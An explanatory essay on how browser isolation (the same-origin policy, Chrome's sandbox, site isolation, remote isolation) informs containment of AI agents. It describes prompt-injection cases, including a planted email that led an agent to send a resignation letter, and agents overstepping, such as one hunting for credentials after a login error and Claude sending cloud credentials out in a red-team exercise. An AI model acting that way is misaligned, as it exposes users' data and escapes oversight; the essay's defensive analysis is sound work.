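# What the history of browser isolation teaches about containing AI agents

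## What browsers and agents isolate, and from whom

A web browser fetches pages from other people's computers and runs the code in them on the user's own machine. Much of that code comes from parties the user has never heard of, and sometimes the site's owner hasn't heard of them either. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages and a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand sites. The same browser holds the user's cookies, the data that keep someone logged in to a bank or mail account. Over about twenty years, browser makers learned to isolate outside code from this private data.

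An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Like a browser, it takes in what strangers have written and acts with the user's authority. The companies that make agents are now building their own forms of isolation, generally called containment, which limit what an agent can do rather than shape what it tends to do.

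### Processes, privileges and sandboxes

The process is the basic unit of isolation inside a computer. It dates from the time when several people first shared one machine and their programs had to be kept from interfering with each other. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the solution was to give each running program its own environment, with its own memory and open files. One process cannot read another's memory. If a user chains several programs together, each receives only what the previous one passes through an explicit channel, such as a temporary file. An early program may have permission to open a protected file, but later programs see only the output passed to them.

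That right to open a protected file is a privilege, meaning a permission that not every program has. Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. A phone's operating system applies the principle when it makes an app ask before using the camera. A sandbox applies it more broadly. It is an environment in which a program can reach only the files, network addresses and system functions it has explicit permission to use.

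Browsers need these distinctions even where all the code is in one programming language. Much of Firefox's interface is written in JavaScript, the language web pages also use, and Mozilla's *Script Security* describes the rules that let the browser's privileged scripts deal safely with scripts from the web. The two kinds of script can look identical, but they have different privileges because they come from different places.

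### What the same-origin policy forbids

Suppose a user is logged in to webmail in one tab and has a news page open in another. If a script on the news page could send requests as the user and read the responses, it could read the inbox. The same-origin policy prevents this by barring a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. *Same Origin Policy*, a document from the web standards body W3C, says the purpose is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. It adds that there is strictly no single policy, because the details differ from one browser function to the next.

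An origin has three parts: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number, which identifies a particular service on the host. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the rule, in which the browser labels each script with the origin of the page it runs on and each piece of data with the origin of the page it belongs to, and grants access only if the two labels are equal. The http and https versions of one page have different origins, and so do www.example.com and example.com. A site is a coarser unit that ignores ports and subdomains, so login.example.com and www.example.com count as one site, as web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains. Site isolation builds on that unit by giving each site its own process.

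The policy does not isolate a page from scripts embedded directly in it. If the news site embeds an advertiser's script this way, the script runs with the news site's origin, and the browser treats whatever it adds to the page as the news site's own. The script still cannot read the mail. The policy also does not restrict what users do themselves. Someone who copies a paragraph from an email into a comment box has moved data between origins, but Wang and colleagues point out that this does not violate the policy, which governs only what software does automatically.

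### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request such as adding a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and what the sandbox permits, and finally the user's request. The harness sends the prompt as text to OpenAI's servers, which convert it into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model works on. The model generates new tokens in reply, and these are converted back into text.

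That reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. The model runs nothing itself. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then replies again, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message to the user.

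A model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the user's next request is added to the same context. When a conversation nears the maximum length, called the context window, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Until then nothing is removed, so a web page that an agent read at its third step is still in the context at its fortieth, when it may be writing an email.

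Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents of the OpenClaw type, which people run on their own computers with access to their files and accounts. All four put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context, and the output of one tool could influence what the agent did with the next. The researchers found no equivalent of the separate memory that an operating system gives each process.

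### Why instructions and data mix

Software has executed data as commands before. In the 1990s attackers discovered that a database would execute fragments of a command typed into a form on a website. The fix was to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such fix. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model takes in both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

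David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence are both text in the same prompt, and the model may act on either. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in content the agent handles gets it to follow someone else's instructions.

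Developers label the different kinds of text a model receives. Codex gives every item in the prompt a role and ranks the roles by priority, with the system's instructions above the user's. Training can make a model respect these labels most of the time. David C argues that these measures overlay a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with more authority than the attacker, who tricks it into using that authority on their behalf.

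### The comparison and its main difference

Browsers and agents are most alike in the agentic browser, which has a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. According to *ceLLMate* (2025), such agents operate with the "ambient authority" of the user's logged-in sessions while they handle untrusted content. The security firm Trail of Bits successfully attacked several of these products and found that they automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests the agent makes (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026).

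Browsers and agents both handle strangers' content while holding the user's authority, but they differ in how that content can use the authority. Iqbal observes that in a browser, what a piece of content can do depends on its type and origin. A link can navigate and a form can submit its fields, but a heading can do neither, whatever its wording. An agent that receives the page as a screenshot or as plain text loses these distinctions, and an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both become text. The heading still cannot send a request, but its wording may lead the agent to send one. Filters that strip hostile code out of web pages do not prevent this, because a sentence in plain English contains no code.

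The exemption for users also stops being harmless. Copying from one site to another by hand was acceptable because a person did it and knew about it, but now the agent does the copying. Wang and colleagues describe a case with no attacker. One page displays another, from a different origin, in a frame, and the user asks for a summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent summarises everything visible, so data from the inner page ends up in the outer one. The browser's origin check is never triggered.

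A browser is separate from the untrusted code it checks. Its origin check compares scheme, host and port, and nothing in a script can change how that comparison works. In an agent, the same model reads untrusted text, assesses whether to trust it and chooses the next action. The text is part of the input to that assessment, so it can influence both the assessment and the action.

An agent includes a harness as well as a model. The harness carries out the model's tool calls and can refuse them. Pirch and colleagues therefore compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the harness to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the rules whatever the user tries. They find that the harness falls short of this role in many of today's OpenClaw-type agents, because the model, tools, memory and file access all share one level of trust. Wang and colleagues instead compare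 the injected text to a script and the agent to a channel through which data flows. It is not obvious which analogy is right, because the model combines roles that no single browser component does. It interprets pages as a renderer process (the low-privilege part of a browser) does, uses logins that a browser would keep in its trusted part, and clicks as a person would.

Agent systems also have more boundaries to isolate than browsers do. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify five where isolation can fail: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment.

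### Three sources of harm

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the risks that isolation is meant to address by where they start. Its *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, lists user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse means a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness, for instance by having it run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. External attackers come in through tools, files or the network, and may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

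The same-origin policy guards against outsiders. Nobody designed it to stop the browser itself from going through the user's mail unprompted, a problem that agents introduce.

A hijacked agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a demonstration on OpenAI's own agentic browser, in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, followed its instructions, and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

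A misaligned agent, in the broad sense, takes harmful actions no one asked for, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) draws on the company's internal log of such behaviour. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began systematically searching settings and configuration files for other credentials.

In March, Anthropic called that behaviour "overeager". It reserved "misaligned" for a model that pursues a goal of its own, which it said it was not then seeing in practice. It has since used the word more broadly. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real-world systems during safety tests. In assessing its own incidents, Anthropic called its models' actions misaligned, although the models were trying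 throughout to solve the exercise they had been given. The broader sense is more useful for anyone building a sandbox, because the sandbox has to hold whether the agent has a goal of its own or has misread the situation.

Real cases do not always fit one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the instructions in 24 of 25 attempts. The researcher was playing an outside attacker, but the instructions came from the legitimate user.

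### Containment, training and approval

Training changes the model's tendencies, and it has improved a good deal. On a benchmark Anthropic cited in May, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The average success rate was 0.09% against Anthropic's newest models with no extra safeguards, and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with full access. Claude's rates are low, but the attacks had been tuned on Opus 4.7 rather than on the models tested, so the figures give little idea of how well a persistent attacker would do by adapting to the newer models.

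Human approval puts a person between the model's decision and its execution, but it depends on that person's attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests it shows them. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks, and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but that would not explain why they got worse during the session. Auto mode, in which a second model screens the actions instead of the person, blocked 89% of the same commands, but it still relies on a model's judgement and missed the other 11%.

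Containment does not depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of action. Anthropic notes that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. The model's defences look for departures from what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect in the February exercise, where the user had typed the request. Either a block on outgoing traffic or a file boundary around the credentials would have stopped the transfer. Anything inside the boundary remains exposed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was built to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and to see only the folder the user has chosen to share, but a compromised Claude could still wreck the files in that folder.

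## From one process to one process per site

### One process for everything

NCSA Mosaic, the browser that popularised the web in 1993, ran in a single process. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, a 2008 paper by Barth, Jackson and Reis on the open-source project behind Google Chrome, reports that most browsers still had that structure, including Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1. The code that interpreted web pages shared its memory with the code that stored passwords and opened files. These browsers enforced the same-origin policy only through checks inside that one process.

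Those checks could fail whenever the program had a serious bug. The worst bugs allow arbitrary code execution, in which a malformed image or script causes the browser to run an attacker's machine instructions. In a single-process browser, these instructions had all the browser's privileges, which in a typical installation of Firefox 3 or Safari 3.1 were all the user's privileges. The attacker could then read any of the user's files, install malware or record keystrokes. Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista could run in a mode that kept it from writing to the user's files, but an attacker could still read them and send them elsewhere. Because all pages shared one process, an ordinary crash in one page also took down the others.

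An attacker could cheaply get people to load a hostile page. Barth and colleagues priced a domain name, a valid certificate and a server at about $5, and an earlier study had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The attacker also needed an unpatched bug, and browser makers could not expect to remove them all. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) says that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of that size, and that a browser spends most of its time handling untrusted input. Chrome's developers therefore assumed that attackers would get in somewhere, and tried to limit what they could do next.

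### Sandboxed renderers

Chrome, which Google released in September 2008, divided the browser into two kinds of process. Renderer processes interpret web pages by parsing HTML, decoding images and running JavaScript. The browser process stores cookies, passwords and history, and handles the network, the screen and the file system. Roughly speaking, each tab had its own renderer.

The developers divided the work between the browser process and the renderers according to where bugs had turned up in the past. Many had been in parsers, so nearly all parsing went to the renderers. Even the small icon that a website shows in its tab is handled this way. The browser process downloads the icon, sends it to a renderer for decoding, and copies the plain bitmap it gets back to the screen. A malicious icon can therefore take over a renderer at most.

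A renderer under an attacker's control should be able to do very little. On Windows, every process has a security token, which the operating system checks before granting access to a file or another protected object. Chrome gave its renderers a token that fails almost every such check. To do anything beyond its own memory, a renderer has to send a request to the browser process. The browser process doesn't fetch local files for ordinary web pages, and it puts downloads in one designated folder. For uploads, it displays the file picker, records the user's choice, and lets the renderer upload only that file. Choosing the file counts as permission, so the user doesn't see a separate confirmation prompt.

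To estimate how much the design would help, Barth and colleagues examined the 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They judged that 87 of these (67%) would have been in the renderer if Chromium had contained them. Of the 54 bugs that allowed arbitrary code execution, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have confined the attacker. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and the researchers could not place the remaining five. These estimates for a new browser are based on bugs in three older ones, and Barth and colleagues call vulnerability counts an imperfect measure. A single published entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs.

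After building the sandbox, but before the first public release, the team learned of a flaw in Chromium's XML parser that let a web page pull in content from addresses it had no right to read. When the researchers tested the flaw, the browser process refused every request for the user's own files, although nobody had designed it with this bug in mind. But it allowed requests for pages on other websites.

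The browser process treated a renderer as a black box that took in HTML and produced pictures, and it let the renderer act on behalf of any website. Only the renderer enforced the same-origin policy, so an attacker who took over a renderer could obtain every website's cookies and every password saved in the browser. The researchers listed this among the threats they did not try to stop. They aimed to prevent attackers from installing malware or stealing files from the computer.

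The Chromium team accepted the gap partly to keep the browser process simple and partly to keep existing websites working. Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the team visited each of the 500 most popular websites by hand to look for breakage. For compatibility, Chromium also ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox by default, with the user's full privileges, because they were built to access the webcam or write to the disk.

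### Research browsers and the Rule of 2

Researchers had already built browsers that kept sites apart. Tahoma, from 2006, ran each web application in its own virtual machine. The site's operator had to publish a manifest listing the addresses that belonged to the application, and the user had to approve each application. OP, from 2008, gave every web page its own process and also put the JavaScript interpreter, the network code and the cookie store into separate processes. Gazelle, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2009, gave each origin its own process, even when one origin's page embedded frames from another.

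All three broke too much of the web to replace an ordinary browser. Barth and colleagues note that OP could not have run Gmail, which needed uploads, downloads and scripts that work across frames. Tahoma made even uploading a file cumbersome. OP's isolation was also weaker than it appeared. If an honest site included an image from an attacker's server, OP decoded the image in the honest site's own process, and a bug in the decoder would have let the attacker take over that process.

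Chromium's developers later summarized the reasoning behind their design in a guideline called the Rule of 2. A piece of code may have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it is written in a language that does not prevent memory errors (such as C or C++), and it runs with high privilege. A renderer has the first two, so it has to run in a sandbox. The browser process is written in C++ and runs with high privilege, so it has to leave complicated parsing to other processes. Rewriting everything in a safer language would also satisfy the rule, but Chrome had more than five million lines of C++ by 2019, according to *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, a talk Reis (2019) gave to students at the University of Washington.

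The rule concerns the user's computer, not which websites share a process. A browser satisfies it equally well whether it puts ten sites in one renderer or gives each site its own.

### An attacker who can lie and an attacker who can read

By 2018 all the major browsers ran web pages in sandboxed renderer processes, but none reliably kept different sites in separate processes. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists the cases in which sites shared a process in Chrome. A frame, which is a page displayed inside another page, usually ran in the same process as the page around it, even if it came from a different site. A link to another site usually opened in the same process. When Chrome had created too many processes, it began to reuse them for new pages, whatever site they came from. An attacker's page could bring a bank's page into its own process by opening it in a frame or a pop-up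 window.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how a team at Google closed this gap, and distinguishes two attackers who might exploit it. The first, the "renderer exploit attacker", has found a bug in the renderer and may control it completely. This attacker can read everything in the renderer's memory and lie to the browser process, for instance by claiming to be the bank's page and asking for the bank's cookies.

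The "memory disclosure attacker" runs an ordinary script that can read the renderer's memory, including data that the same-origin policy puts off limits. It is the weaker of the two attackers because it cannot take over the renderer or forge requests, but it became the more urgent threat in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre.

Spectre exploits a technique processors use to save time. When a processor has to wait for a value that will determine what a program does next, it guesses and works ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it touched stay in its cache, a small store of recently used memory that is measurably faster to read. A script can make the processor touch memory that the script isn't allowed to read, then infer its contents from the timing. Browser makers had no bug to patch, because the browser's code correctly refused the access and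 the processor leaked the value anyway. Processor makers were unlikely to give up working ahead, because so much of their chips' speed depends on it.

Browser makers first tried to stop the leak inside the process. Most made the clocks available to scripts less precise, rounding them to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets parts of a program share memory, because attackers could use it to build a precise clock. Reis and colleagues judged these measures ineffective, because scripts have many other ways to measure time and attackers can magnify timing differences until a coarse clock can detect them. The measures also hurt legitimate software such as the design program AutoCAD, which relied on SharedArrayBuffer.

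A second approach was to change how browsers compile JavaScript so that the processor would not work ahead into forbidden memory. Variants of the attack kept appearing, and some of the changes slowed certain programs by up to 15%. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

Site isolation assumes that a script can read everything in its process, so it puts the data worth stealing in another process. Once it was in place, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the changes to the compiler. Security then depended on the operating system and the processor to keep processes separate. Some attacks related to Spectre can cross that boundary, including versions of Meltdown, an attack published at the same time that reads the operating system kernel's memory. Site isolation doesn't stop these attacks, and Reis and colleagues say it has to be combined with updates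 to operating systems and hardware.

### How site isolation works

Before a tab or frame displays a page, the browser process works out the site from the page's address and picks a renderer that it has locked to that site. If the user follows a link to another site, the browser process swaps in a different renderer, though the tab looks the same. It can save memory by putting pages from the same site in one renderer, but it must keep different sites separate even if that takes more renderers than its target. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* gives the example of a computer with a target of at most 100 renderers and 50 tabs open from each of two sites. Another tab from either site shares an existing renderer, while a tab from a third site gets a 101st.

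Frames were the hardest part, because browser engines had always been built to run everything on a page in one process. Reis and colleagues illustrate the new arrangement with a page at a.com/1 that has two frames, one showing a.com/2 and the other b.com/3. The b.com document contains a frame showing a.com/4. These four documents come from two sites, so the page needs two renderers. The three a.com documents share renderer A, even though one of them is inside b.com's frame, because documents from the same site may be allowed to read and change each other directly, which requires shared memory. The b.com document goes into renderer B.

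Renderer A still needs a way to refer to the b.com frame, so it keeps a proxy, a placeholder with none of the frame's contents. Suppose a.com/2 sends a message to b.com/3, as browsers allow. Renderer A addresses the message to the proxy, and the browser process forwards it to the real document in renderer B. The script on a.com never gains access to b.com's memory.

The display needs similar care, because a picture of a bank statement reveals as much as its text. Each renderer paints only its own documents, and another process combines the results. The example has three painted areas: one for a.com/1 and a.com/2 together, one for b.com/3 and one for a.com/4. No renderer receives the combined picture, but an agent that works from screenshots does. Searching for a word on the page also had to change, because the browser process now has to collect matches from each renderer without revealing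 to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame.

Separating documents by site is not enough, because pages can load images, scripts and style sheets from other sites. A hostile page could request a file of private data as an image. The image would fail to appear, but the data would already be in the page's renderer, where the page could use Spectre to read it. Chrome's developers therefore added a filter, Cross-Origin Read Blocking, to the network code, which runs outside the renderers. It blocks HTML, XML and JSON from other sites, since those formats usually carry private data and a page has no legitimate reason to load them as images or scripts.

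Websites often mislabel their files, and many serve JavaScript labeled as HTML. A filter that relied on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses. Chrome's filter also checks the beginning of the file to confirm the label, which reduces the share of blocked responses to below 1%. When it cannot confirm the label, it generally lets the file through, because the developers prioritized keeping websites working over complete protection.

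Separate processes and the filter are enough to stop an attacker who can only read. If the attacker can also lie about which site a renderer belongs to, the browser process needs further checks. When a renderer requests cookies, saved passwords, stored data or camera access, the browser process checks the request against the site it has locked that renderer to, regardless of which site the renderer names. An uncompromised renderer never requests another site's data, because its own checks prevent it, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

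Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let a page bypass the same-origin policy and read another site's documents. Site isolation blocks these bugs by design, within the limits of what it covers. Chrome received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before it adopted site isolation and two in the six months after, and site isolation blocked both of the later bugs. These numbers are small, and some bug hunters had probably moved on to other targets, as the researchers expected.

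### What it cost

The work took five years. Around 350 people added or changed almost 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. The developers introduced the change in steps, so that they would find problems while few people were affected. Chrome 56 used separate processes only to keep web pages away from browser extensions, which involved about 1% of page loads. From Chrome 63, companies could switch on isolation for sites they selected.

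To measure the effect on performance, Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome 69 users on Windows for two weeks in October 2018. With site isolation, the median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Total memory use rose by only 9–13%, because each renderer had less to do and the median renderer used about half as much memory. The time until a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25%. Chrome hid most of the delay by starting the new renderer while it waited for the network, and by keeping a spare one ready.

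Some cases were worse than these averages. Going back to a previous page, which often needs no network, took 28% longer at the fast end of the range, or 227 milliseconds instead of 177. In a laboratory test with a single tab open, one gaming site that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory. Real users rarely saw memory increases this large, since they tend to have several tabs open whose frames can share processes.

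Few websites broke. The main visible change was that a page's frames no longer updated their layout at the same time, so a frame might receive a message before its size had updated. The team received around 20 reports of bugs in the implementation, and none was serious enough for the team to turn the feature off.

### Why sites and not origins

The same-origin policy protects origins, so an origin would have been the natural unit for a process. The research browsers had used origins or smaller units. Chrome could not, because of an old feature called document.domain. Two pages at mail.example.com and login.example.com have different origins, but if both set document.domain to example.com, each could read and change the other. A browser could not have provided this direct access between separate processes, and it had no way to determine in advance which pages would use the feature, because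 they set document.domain after loading. Up to 13.4% of page loads used it. Setting document.domain does not change a page's site, so Chrome's developers chose the site as the unit instead.

As a result, a compromised page on one subdomain could still attack the others. For compatibility, images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites also still enter a page's renderer, as do private files that the filter cannot identify. In the months after the launch, Chrome's developers counted 14 bugs that let an attacker steal images or media from another site, and five that revealed information across processes through the timing of events. At least one bug caused the browser process to put an attacker's page in the same renderer as its victim. Caches and storage shared by several sites also leak information, which process boundaries do not prevent.

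The main obstacle to finer isolation has since shrunk, because Chrome now blocks changes to document.domain by default unless a site opts to keep the feature. Separate processes for each origin are still optional. A website can request one, but Chromium does not guarantee it and weighs the benefit against compatibility and the number of processes. Some finer divisions have become standard. For example, since version 127, desktop Chrome has run sandboxed frames, which websites use to display content they do not trust, in a separate process even when the content comes from the same site.

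### Where browsers stand in 2026

Google turned on site isolation for all sites in desktop Chrome with version 67, in 2018. At first it protected only against attackers who could read memory. By version 77, in 2019, the browser's checks for false claims from a compromised renderer were complete enough for Google to rely on them too. According to Chromium's overview page, *Site Isolation*, Android also got site isolation in version 77, but only for sites that users log into, on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. Isolating those sites increased memory use on Android by about 3–5%. Mozilla followed with desktop Firefox in 2021.

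| Browser | Site isolation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows, Mac, Linux and ChromeOS | Every site has its own processes |
| Chrome on Android, 2 GB of memory or more | Selected sites only, chiefly those the user logs into |
| Chrome on Android with less memory, and web pages shown inside Android apps through WebView | None |
| Chrome on iPhones and iPads | None, because it runs on Apple's WebKit engine |
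| Firefox on desktop | On since 2021 |
| Safari | In development, and apparently off by default as of June |

On Android, Chrome gives some sites their own process and puts the rest in shared ones. Chrome's developers distinguish two kinds of check. "Jail" checks stop a process locked to one site from reaching any other site's data. "Citadel" checks stop a shared process from reaching the data of sites that have their own. These checks protect a bank the user logs into from a compromised news page, but not two news pages in the same shared process from each other.

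Apple has been slower. In February 2025, Wilander (2025) opened a public entry, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, for the work in WebKit, Safari's engine, and noted that Apple had tracked it internally for quite some time. At the end of May 2026, Liu (2026) proposed in WebKit's bug tracker a way to test the engine as if site isolation were on by default, and the project adopted it in early June. The need for such a test implies that site isolation was not yet on by default.

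Chrome's version of site isolation still needs repairs. In June 2026 Google disclosed that a flaw in the successor to Chrome's cross-site filter let a specially made page bypass the isolation. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11179* (2026) reproduces the official record, which rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions before 149.0.7827.53 as vulnerable.

### Lessons for design

Chrome's developers came to treat a compromised renderer as normal because they kept finding ways to compromise one. Chromium reports 10 potentially exploitable bugs in renderer code in version 69, then 5, 13, 13 and 15 in the next four versions. The number did not fall, despite years of automated testing, training for developers and rewards for people who reported bugs. Even a large drop would not have changed the conclusion, since a determined attacker needs only one bug. The same reasoning applies to agents.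 Prompt injections now succeed against the best models in a small fraction of attempts, but the designer of an agent's sandbox should still assume that one has worked.

If a component may be compromised, the checks on it have to run outside it and rely on facts it cannot change. Chrome's browser process checks a renderer's requests against the lock it assigned to that renderer before any page loaded. In an agent, the natural place for such checks is the harness, since every tool call passes through it. But checking requests protects only data the component does not already have. Before Chrome 67, a renderer could hold both a bank's data and an attacker's page, and the browser process could not have taken the data back. Similarly, if an agent has an email and a stranger's web page in one context, its harness can refuse to send the email's contents somewhere, but it cannot keep the web page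 from influencing what the model does with them.

The outside checks can also be wrong. Of the 11 severe bugs that Barth and colleagues assigned to the browser process, eight came from passing values to the operating system without checking them properly. More sandboxing would not have helped, because the browser eventually has to pass values to the operating system. A harness has the same problem with any tool the agent needs. It may correctly allow the agent to send email but fail to detect that a particular email is harmful.

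How finely a system can isolate depends on what its users refuse to give up. Tahoma, OP and Gazelle had stricter boundaries than Chrome, but Chrome's approach reached ordinary users because their websites kept working. Speed and memory also matter. *Add the most basic support for sharing a web process across sites* (Niwa, 2025) proposed letting WebKit put frames from several sites into one shared "slush bucket" process to improve performance, which gives up some of the separation between them. Agents will probably face more pressure to weaken isolation than browsers did, because people often use them to combine information from different places. An agent that compares prices at ten shops has to bring the results together somewhere, so it couldn't finish the job if each context were limited to one shop.

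## Running the browser on another machine

Site isolation keeps websites apart, but the browser still runs on the user's computer, so an attacker who breaks out of the renderer's sandbox can reach the user's files. Remote browser isolation moves the browser to a separate machine and sends the user only a rendering of each page.

The idea is older than Chrome. In the 1990s many web pages contained Java applets, small programs that the browser downloaded and ran, and some applets had escaped Java's sandbox through bugs. *Secure Execution of Java Applets using a Remote Playground*, by Malkhi and Reiter, proposed running applets on a dedicated machine called the playground. A server between the browser and the web sent each applet to the playground and gave the browser a small trusted program instead, which drew windows and buttons and reported the user's clicks. The server also altered the applet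 so that whatever it displayed appeared in the user's browser. Malkhi and Reiter assumed that a hostile applet might take over the playground completely, so they kept the user's files off it and suggested putting it outside the organisation's firewall.

### How a remote session works

Modern services do the same with the whole browser. When the user opens an address, the request goes to the service, which runs a browser for that user in a temporary environment on its own machines. The remote browser downloads the page, runs its scripts and sends the user a rendering. The user's clicks and keystrokes go back to the remote browser, which applies them to the page and sends an updated rendering. When the session ends, the service discards the environment, along with any malware it has picked up. CISA's *Securing Web Browsers and Defending Against Malvertising for Federal Agencies* (2023), guidance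 from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that this approach treats all web traffic as untrusted. The service can therefore contain an attack without recognising it.

Running a browser on another machine does not isolate the websites inside it from each other. If a bank's page and a hostile page are open in the same remote browser, only the same-origin policy and site isolation keep them apart, just as on a laptop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Steps to Secure Web Browsing* (2018) treats cloud browsers and site isolation as separate measures and advises administrators to consider both.

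### Three ways to send a page

The simplest method is to stream pictures of the page to the user, so that none of the page's code reaches the user's machine. This takes a lot of bandwidth, and doubling a screen's width and height quadruples the number of pixels. It also adds delay, because each keystroke has to reach the remote machine and a new picture has to come back. Cloudflare's *Redefining browser isolation security* (2023) notes that the delay grows when users are far from the data centre. In thume.ca's *Latency testing remote browsing* (2022), an engineer who tested one streamed browser with a light sensor describes how hard it is to make such a product feel responsive on a high-resolution display.

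A second method is to send a cleaned copy of the page. The remote browser runs the page's scripts, then sends the resulting text, layout and images, without the scripts, for the user's own browser to display. Text stays sharp and the method needs much less bandwidth. But the user's browser again parses material from an untrusted page, so the protection depends on how well the service cleans it. A page may also break if the cleaning removes something it needs.

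The remaining method sends drawing commands. Chrome and Firefox draw pages with a graphics library called Skia, which receives commands to put text or a shape at a certain position. The service intercepts these commands and sends them to the user's browser, which carries them out. Some applications, including Google Sheets, draw their own content in an area of the page called a canvas, and Cloudflare's service used to send these areas as bitmaps. Cloudflare's *Canvas Remoting optimizes performance for productivity applications* (2026) reports that sending drawing commands instead cut the bandwidth for Microsoft Word and other Office applications by 90%.

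| Method | What reaches the user's browser | Bandwidth and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Pictures of the page | High bandwidth, and delay that grows with distance | Sluggish on slow connections |
| Cleaned copy | Text, layout and images from the page, without its scripts | Low bandwidth, little delay in displaying the page | Cleaning can miss something hostile or break the page |
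| Drawing commands | Instructions for drawing text, shapes and images | Usually less bandwidth than pixels | The user's browser needs extra code to carry out the commands |

Much of the case for each method comes from companies that sell it. Cloudflare's *What is browser isolation?* describes drawing commands as potentially faster and more secure than either alternative. Menlo Security's *Considerations on Closing the Browser Security Gap, Part 5* (2026) criticises pixel streaming for lag and broken websites and recommends the company's own cleaned-copy method.

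Whatever the format, software on the user's computer has to process what the remote machine sends, and a bug in that software could let an attacker in. Malkhi and Reiter had already identified the display connection as the remaining way into the user's machine, so their system generally passed only simple values such as numbers and strings. For a similar reason, Chrome's browser process accepts only a plain bitmap of a website's icon. Of the three formats, pixels are closest to that bitmap and a cleaned copy is furthest from it.

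### The US Defense Department's deployment

The US Defense Department runs a remote isolation programme called Cloud Based Internet Isolation. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) tried two products as prototypes. In August 2020, DISA (2020) announced an agreement with the contractor By Light, worth up to $198.9 million over as many as five years. The service uses Menlo Security's product. *Cloud Based Internet Isolation Service* (2026), the notice for the contract that followed in May 2026, gives a value of $298.1 million and about 3.2 million users, or less than $19 per user per year if the contract runs for its full five years. The actual cost could be higher, since orders since 2020 had reached $306 million, about 50% above the original ceiling, according to Washington Technology's *By Light wins $298M DISA secure browser recompete* (2026).

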